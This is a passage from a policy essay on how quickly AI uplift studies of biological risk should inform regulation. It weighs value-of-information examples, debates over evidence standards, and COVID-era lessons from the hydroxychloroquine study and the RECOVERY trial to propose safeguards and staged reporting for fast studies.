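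But officials could use the dilemma alone to justify almost any rule or delay, and Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations. Officials still have to estimate how much harm each mistake would do. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes responding to the dilemma with adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they do not know, monitor the results and revise the rules. This is sensible as long as institutions do revise the rules, which is the hardest part.

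*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on the danger of acting too early. Its 17 authors published it on 24 September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard", since major legislation based on a poor understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They noted, for example, that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act.

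The worked example supports this argument when rules are expensive. If the precaution cost 50 instead of 20, acting would be worthwhile only at a probability above 50 per cent. The slow trial's 67 per cent would justify acting but the quick study's 31 per cent would not, so policymakers would be right to ask for better evidence.

Opponents of regulation can also use the demand for evidence to put off any rule. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed during the debate over SB 1047 that many of those calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe. The implication was that lawmakers should leave such risks alone until researchers knew more. Bommasani and colleagues, who did not go that far, wanted much more research on biological and other extreme risks, greater transparency from developers, and an early-warning system based on laboratory tests and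 reports of real misuse. But they did not say how much evidence would be enough, so an opponent could always say there was not yet enough.

Under the proposed blueprint, experts and officials would agree in advance which policy responses should follow which findings, such as a model reaching a specific capability. People who disagree about how likely a finding is could still agree on the response. Quick evidence would also be harder to abuse, because nobody could decide what a result meant after seeing whether they liked it.

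Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. Researchers also tend to study effects that are easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings.

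Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their systems (substantive regulation) from rules about how they go about it (process regulation). In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, Britain had adopted only one of the 15, a government institute to study AI.

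This is the most useful distinction in the debate. In the example, a rule that got the slow trial's result to officials in time would be worth 6.3, so it would be worth adopting at any cost below that, even without an alarm first. But Casper and colleagues take the costs a little too lightly. They are probably right that registering a model involves only some extra paperwork, but independent risk assessment is more demanding. The largest companies can afford a trial like Active Site's, but requiring such trials of all developers could be a heavy burden on smaller ones.

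Critics also worry that reporting rules are the first step towards bans. Casper and colleagues reply that a ban would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how democratic decisions should work. That is a good answer if lawmakers hear the information with its caveats. But the classroom exercise lost its caveats as others cited it, which suggests that lawmakers sometimes won't hear them.

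Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which for years used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They also note that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 statement had business affiliations that it did not list. These affiliations are worth disclosing, but they do not show that the statement's argument is wrong. The historical comparison is also limited because, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes, some leaders of AI companies draw attention to the risks of their own products, which tobacco companies did not do. *Smokescreen* offers a cynical explanation, that companies may exaggerate the dangers so that regulators turn to them for guidance. Financial interests could therefore distort the evidence in either direction.

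The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and Casper both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and both want developers to disclose more. California has since moved in this direction with SB 53, which requires transparency about safety plans and incidents and was enacted a year after the veto of SB 1047. The remaining disagreement is mostly about rules that would stop or delay a release, and quick uplift studies would matter most for those rules.

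### Will a temporary rule end?

Some defenders of open models also object that temporary rules tend to stay. In an online discussion of the 2023 exercises, one participant argued that a study without a control group was still enough to justify temporary regulation while researchers did better work. A critic replied that they would worry much less if they believed the rules would end. They did not, because regulators dislike risk and many campaigners want limits on computing power to become stricter over time.

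The supporter then explained that "temporary" meant a time limit or a scheduled review. But they did not expect the restrictions to end in practice, because they thought better evaluations would confirm the danger. This forecast is honest, but it also shows why the critic was suspicious, since people who propose a temporary rule often already favor a permanent one.

If the critic is right, quick evidence loses much of its value. In the version of the example where the trial arrives halfway, a 50% chance that officials don't lift the precaution would halve the quick study's advantage over waiting, from 1.4 to 0.7. The advantage would disappear if they never lifted it, but if the critic is only partly right, acting on the quick study is still better than waiting.

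A reversible precaution requires rules that are adopted and repealed as the evidence changes, and the record so far gives little reason to expect that. Executive Order 14110 was revoked after about fifteen months, but no uplift study is known to have contributed to the revocation. A statute is much harder to repeal than an executive order.

Lawmakers can make reversal more likely by writing an end date into the rule, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it. They can also state in advance which trial result would end the rule, and fund the trial at the same time. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator never has reason to abandon an adaptive speed limit later, even if nothing binds the regulator to it. This result is only partly reassuring, because the regulator in the model wants what is best for society and follows the evidence, and the critic's complaint was that real regulators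 don't.

### Deciding what to send

Officials already receive plenty of research that no journal has reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on AI sent to American federal agencies. The comments cited preprints and peer-reviewed articles in almost equal numbers, and every type of commenter cited both. Withholding one more preprint would do little to raise the general standard of evidence, so it matters more that researchers describe the preprint's weaknesses clearly.

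Being cited by an agency is also a poor measure of success. Tran and colleagues mention an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Before they hurry, researchers should allow for the chance that officials won't act on their findings. If officials had a one-in-three chance of acting on an alarm, the value of the quick controlled study would fall from 2.8 to 0.9, and the benefit would disappear if a false alarm reduced trust by just over 5 units.

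Tran and colleagues also distinguish issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, from honest brokers, who use it to show officials the range of options. Both roles are legitimate, but fragile evidence suits honest brokers better. An advocate who relies on a weak study has to defend it against critics, whereas a broker can say that the result supports a short delay but not a ban.

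A quick study is most worth sending when it includes a comparison group, officials could still decide either way, and no better evidence will arrive in time. The case for sending it is stronger if officials can easily withdraw a measure based on it, or if waiting would allow an irreversible model release. Some findings, such as the hackathon's evidence that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, are useful without a comparison group.

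The same reasoning applies to reassuring results. If officials in the example had started with a probability of 30 per cent, they would have taken the precaution without any study. A null result from the quick controlled study would lower that probability to about 10 per cent and save them the expense, which makes the study worth 6.4. The same result would be worth nothing to officials who never intended to act.

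*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests asking whether the same action would make sense under each possibility the evidence leaves open. DNA screening passes this test because it is useful with or without chatbots. Its supporters therefore gain little by citing a fragile uplift study, and they risk losing trust if the study turns out to be wrong. A ban on open-weight models makes sense only if the models add substantial danger, so the case for it depends heavily on the quality of the uplift evidence.

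Researchers should keep a quick result out of a policy debate if they would have recommended the same rule whatever they had found. They should also wait if a full comparison will be ready before officials decide. If the proposed rule would be expensive and hard to repeal, they should wait until they can estimate how often their method raises false alarms.

An uncontrolled exercise can still help research funders decide which chatbots need a proper trial. In the original example, its alarm raises the probability of danger from 10 to 18 per cent. That is too low to justify the precaution, but it nearly doubles the value of a slow trial that arrives in time, from 6.3 to 12.3. If a trial costs 5 units, running one for every chatbot brings an average net gain of 1.3, while running one only after an alarm brings 3.2. The exercise is therefore worth 1.9 to a funder, even though it was worth nothing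 as a reason for a rule.

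## How can a study be made quick without becoming fragile?

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors could not wait years to learn which existing drugs helped their patients. A small French study of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, came out in March 2020, and the first results from RECOVERY, a large randomised trial in British hospitals, followed in June. Both were quick by the standards of medical research, but only RECOVERY's findings held up.

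### Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone

The French team submitted its paper on 16 March, and the journal accepted it the next day, according to the review *COVID-19 Research*. After six days, 70 per cent of the patients who took hydroxychloroquine had cleared the virus, compared with 12.5 per cent of the control group. But the team had not assigned patients at random. According to *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, the team also left six treated patients out of the analysis, including one who died and three who went into intensive care, and had no sixth-day result for five of the 16 people in the control group.

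These gaps could account for most of the difference. The percentages correspond to 14 of 20 treated patients and 2 of 16 controls. The study doesn't rule out the least favourable case, in which the six omitted patients were not cured and the five missing controls were. The cure rates would then be 14 of 26 treated patients and 7 of 16 controls, or 54 and 44 per cent.

On 28 March the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, authorised emergency use of the drug for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The BMJ reports that President Trump had already praised the drug and cited the French study, and that the agency admitted it was relying on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The FDA (2020) later listed the French study among its reasons for the authorisation, along with laboratory experiments, a brief report on 100 Chinese patients and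 other countries' treatment guidelines.

The agency revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of treatment. The agency had asked for reports on how patients fared, but it received outcomes for only 1,763 patients, with no comparison group. A temporary measure does not produce good evidence unless someone runs a trial alongside it.

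*Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* (Knowlson and Torgerson, 2020) reports that the RECOVERY trial began enrolling patients on 19 March, nine days after its team submitted the protocol. It enrolled 11,303 people at 175 hospitals in 81 days. On 5 June the investigators announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. Of the 1,542 patients assigned to the drug, 25.7 per cent died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 per cent of the 3,132 who received usual care.

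Eleven days later, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did save lives. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) compares 2,104 patients assigned to the drug with 4,321 who received usual care. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with dexamethasone.

| Patients | Ratio of death rates | 95% confidence interval |
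|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| On oxygen only | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| On neither | 1.22 | 0.86 to 1.75 |

RECOVERY was reliable partly because of its size, but random assignment and complete data did more for its reliability than size could have done without them. The FDA also relied on a randomised trial that found hydroxychloroquine did not help people clear the virus, and that trial had just 150 patients, about as many as the Active Site trial. By contrast, a large analysis of hospital records from several countries was retracted by its authors after only two weeks.

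### What made RECOVERY fast

The designers of the RECOVERY trial kept the work for busy hospitals to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (Buccheri, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-page leaflet for patients, 20 minutes of training for staff, and a one-page form to complete at enrolment and again at the end. The main outcome was death within 28 days, which doesn't require an expert to score. The team used health service numbers to link patients to national records, so it could follow them even if they moved to another hospital.

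RECOVERY was also a platform trial, in which several treatments share a control group and researchers can add or drop treatments without starting again. Steroids were in one of the first versions of the protocol, according to *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap*, so the dexamethasone result came quickly mainly because the design was simple. Treatments added later also benefited from joining a trial that was already running. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that RECOVERY tested 14 treatments in adults in its first two years.

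Uplift researchers cannot copy all of this. Hospitals already had thousands of patients, and the health service would have recorded their deaths anyway. An uplift team has to find and pay its participants, and experts have to score the plans or check the laboratory samples.

Uplift researchers can prepare before a policy window opens. They can write and pilot the tasks, agree on the scoring, obtain ethics approval and keep a list of willing participants. A team that had done this could begin a planning study the same week an agency asked for comments. Active Site spent more than a year on its trial, much of it on preparation, and the next team would not have to repeat all of that work.

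### A large trial every six months

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, proposed something similar in his February 2026 post for METR. He wants large trials about twice a year, and more often later. Companies would still run benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on every new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the scores. Benchmarks used to be reassuring because models scored worse than experts. Models now outscore experts on most of them, so the scores no longer rule out danger, but they don't establish it either.

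To illustrate the check, suppose a trial tests three chatbots that scored 40, 55 and 70 per cent on a benchmark, and finds that they raise beginners' success in the laboratory by 0, 3 and 12 percentage points. If a company then finishes a chatbot that scores 60 per cent, officials have some basis for expecting a modest gain. If the new chatbot scores 90 per cent, it is outside the range the trial covered, and officials need a new trial. The 2025 trial could not provide such a scale because its participants could choose among several models.

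Testing several models in one trial also reduces the number of participants needed, because the models can share a control group. With 75 people per group, three separate trials would need 450 participants, while one trial of three models would need 300. But if 7 per cent of beginners succeed without AI, reliably detecting a small gain, such as a rise to 10 per cent, takes more than a thousand people per group. Regular trials of a realistic size could therefore link benchmark scores only to large gains.

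Righetti excludes releases that nobody can roll back, as well as cases where the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the next trial is too far away. He adds that a trial may underestimate real-world risk, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Policymakers should therefore weigh trials together with other evidence.

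Trials run every six months could still produce late results. A model released just after one trial begins might wait six months for the next, and then another eight weeks while participants finish. If the paper took six more months, as it did after the 2025 trial, the result would arrive 14 months after the model's release. Righetti believes experienced teams can shorten uplift trials without making them less rigorous, but to avoid this delay they would also have to report the main comparison before the full paper is ready. RECOVERY did this when it announced its dexamethasone result eight days after it stopped enrolling patients for that comparison.

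In a footnote, he suggests a continuous trial for periods when officials need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting participants and observe how they performed as new models came out. This design would come closest to RECOVERY. The team would need to keep assigning some new participants to use only the internet, because a control group from January may be a poor comparison for a chatbot released in June.

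Researchers running a continuous trial are also tempted to stop when the results look striking. If they test the data five times at the usual 0.05 threshold, the overall chance of a false positive rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. RECOVERY had an independent committee examine the accumulating results, and planned to publish early only if the evidence on deaths was strong. An uplift trial could use the same arrangement, with a stricter threshold for early results.

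### Safeguards for a short study

Not every team can run a platform trial, and some policy windows last only a few weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, contains 33 guidelines, several of which a short study can follow without much extra time. It does not estimate how long each takes, so the table gives rough guesses for a planning study whose participants work for a few hours each. The table also includes an invited critic, which is not among the 33.

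| Safeguard | Problem it prevents | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-only group | Nobody can tell what the chatbot added | A few days of sessions |
| Registered outcome and forecasts | Researchers pick the most striking result, or everyone says they expected it | Two to five days |
| Blinded scoring | Scorers favour the result they expect | One or two days |
| Stated smallest detectable effect | Readers take a null result as proof of safety | A few hours |
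| Rapid outside review | The team misses its own errors | About a week |
| Critic invited in advance | The design can support only one conclusion | Three to five days |

Some of this work can happen in parallel, so the whole set might add two or three weeks. That fits within a 30- or 60-day comment period, but for a hearing announced a week ahead, the team would need to have prepared most of the study beforehand.

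The guidelines ask researchers to keep conditions for the internet-only group identical to those for the AI group, except for access to AI. They also recommend measuring participants' expertise and experience with AI, then balancing the groups on both. A short questionnaire is enough for this, and balancing reduces the risk that most of the capable people end up in one group by chance. Short studies have an advantage because participants can't consult a chatbot at home if the whole task takes one supervised session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants who know each other may still share information, and that incentives can greatly affect performance, so researchers should separate the participants and offer both groups the same rewards.

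Under the guidelines, researchers should choose a single main outcome before they start and, if they later change it, report both the original analysis and the new one. This would have settled much of the dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study, which had no main outcome.

Forecasts add no delay if researchers collect them while participants are working. Active Site contacted the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the last month of its laboratory sessions. Forecasters can also say beforehand what a result would mean. When Parry and colleagues asked about a future trial that found a fivefold uplift, forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Officials can disagree with that judgement, but the forecasters made it before the trial, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the result.

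**Blinded scoring.** Scorers should not know which participants used a chatbot. The guidelines recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the answers and using scorers who have no other part in the study. They also suggest checking that agreement between scorers is at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scorers may still guess a participant's group from the length of an answer, but a fixed format with a word limit would make this harder.

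**The smallest detectable effect.** A power calculation takes an afternoon, but it may show that the planned study is too small. The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody has a better estimate, with a significance threshold of 0.005. At 80 per cent power, that requires roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, far more than most short studies can recruit. With 50 in each group and the usual 0.05 threshold, a study can reliably detect only effects of about 0.56 standard deviations or more. Such a study can still be worth doing if that figure appears next to the result.

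Better-designed tasks can get more information from the same participants. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into independent parts, so that a participant who fails the first can still attempt the second.

**Outside review.** A quick review can be a poor one, as with the French hydroxychloroquine paper, which was reviewed in a day. Review works better if reviewers read the plan before the study begins, so that they have only the data and conclusions left to check at the end. They should rerun the analysis and compare a sample of the scores with the participants' original work. These checks might have caught the coding error in the Active Site trial that Rodriguez and colleagues corrected more than a year later. Reviewers who need to see hazardous answers can read them under a confidentiality agreement.

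1a3orn suggests paying a trusted opponent to examine one's reasoning. A research team could do this before collecting data by sending the opponent its plan, asking what result would change their mind, and publishing the reply with the study. Such a critic would probably have pressed the hackathon team for a search-only control group. The critic should have a deadline and no veto, or an argument about design could make the team miss the policy deadline.

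Choosing only a few steps conflicts with the guidelines paper, which argues that its 33 guidelines depend on one another, so strength in one area does not make up for a gap elsewhere. Registration offers little protection, for example, if researchers do not report all their outcomes. The paper also says that experts should review and pilot the framework before anyone uses it to design studies or inform policy. Both warnings are reasonable, but a team with four weeks cannot follow every guideline, and a controlled study with a few safeguards is still much better than another uncontrolled exercise. The team should narrow its claims to reflect the steps it skipped.

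### Reporting in stages

RECOVERY's investigators called their June announcement preliminary, but it contained the number of patients, the size of the effect and the confidence intervals. Knowlson and Torgerson found only trivial differences between those figures and the ones in the journal paper of 17 July. They estimate that waiting for the paper would have led to more than 200 additional deaths in Britain. That estimate may be too high, because it assumes that every hospital adopted the treatment at once, but the case for announcing early is strong.

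RAND published its interim report before the study had its main result. An interim report should state in its first sentence what is missing, how many participants the figures include and when the full result is due. The hydroxychloroquine announcement did part of this by stating that follow-up was complete for just over 80 per cent of patients.

What an interim result can support depends on how much of the comparison exists.

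| What researchers have | Suitable opening label | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers only | "We have not yet compared these with an internet search" | Funding a controlled study, or asking companies for information |
| Part of the comparison | "Based on 60 of 100 participants; the difference may change" | A short precaution that officials can easily lift |
| The full comparison | "Applies to these chatbots, tasks and participants" | A longer-lasting rule for similar systems |

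The middle row also applies only if the team planned to look at the data at that point. When a release is irreversible, weaker evidence can justify a temporary delay, as the value-of-information example showed, but the label should be just as plain.

Interim results, especially null results, also need an expiry date. A sensible rule would retire an interim result when the full result appears, when a new model scores well above those in the study on relevant benchmarks, or after six months (the interval in Righetti's proposal), whichever comes first. After a result expires, officials could still cite it as history, but they should ask the researchers before using it to describe current models.

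Researchers should not rely on journals to spread a correction. Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has “major methodological shortcomings”* (2020) reports that by July 2020 an outside reviewer had found "gross methodological shortcomings" in the French study. The journal did not retract it until December 2024 (Fortune, 2024), four and a half years after the FDA revoked the authorisation. RECOVERY's investigators helped the FDA act sooner by sending it their preliminary hydroxychloroquine figures directly, in a letter dated 10 June 2020, five days before the revocation.

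An uplift team can do the same if it keeps a list of every office that received the interim report. When the full result is ready, the team should send each office one page with the old figure, the new one and any recommendation that no longer holds. It should also put this notice at the top of the online interim report and add it to the public record of any consultation that received the interim report. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a material change, such as a final estimate outside the interim confidence interval. It should write to recipients even if nothing has changed, because otherwise they can't tell whether the interim result was confirmed or the full result is late.

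### Rewriting a conclusion from 2023

The guidelines include a template for claims that a trial can support, with blanks for the participants and task, the AI system, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison, the period and the limits of the finding. Hong and colleagues could fill in every blank for the Active Site trial, despite its null result.

Soice and colleagues could not do so for their 2023 classroom exercise. They wrote in their abstract that "LLMs will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone had credibly identified such agents. The exercise had no comparison group, so the blanks for the effect and the comparison stay empty, and the word "will" turns an hour in a classroom into a forecast. A version that the design supports would read:

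In a June 2023 study, three groups of students without scientific training used chatbots and search engines for one hour. The chatbots named four viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them. The study did not test whether the students could have found this information with a search engine alone, or whether anyone could have carried out the steps.

This version is less alarming, but it still supports the paper's recommendation that outside specialists test new models before release. A legislator can also learn from it which comparison those specialists should make first.
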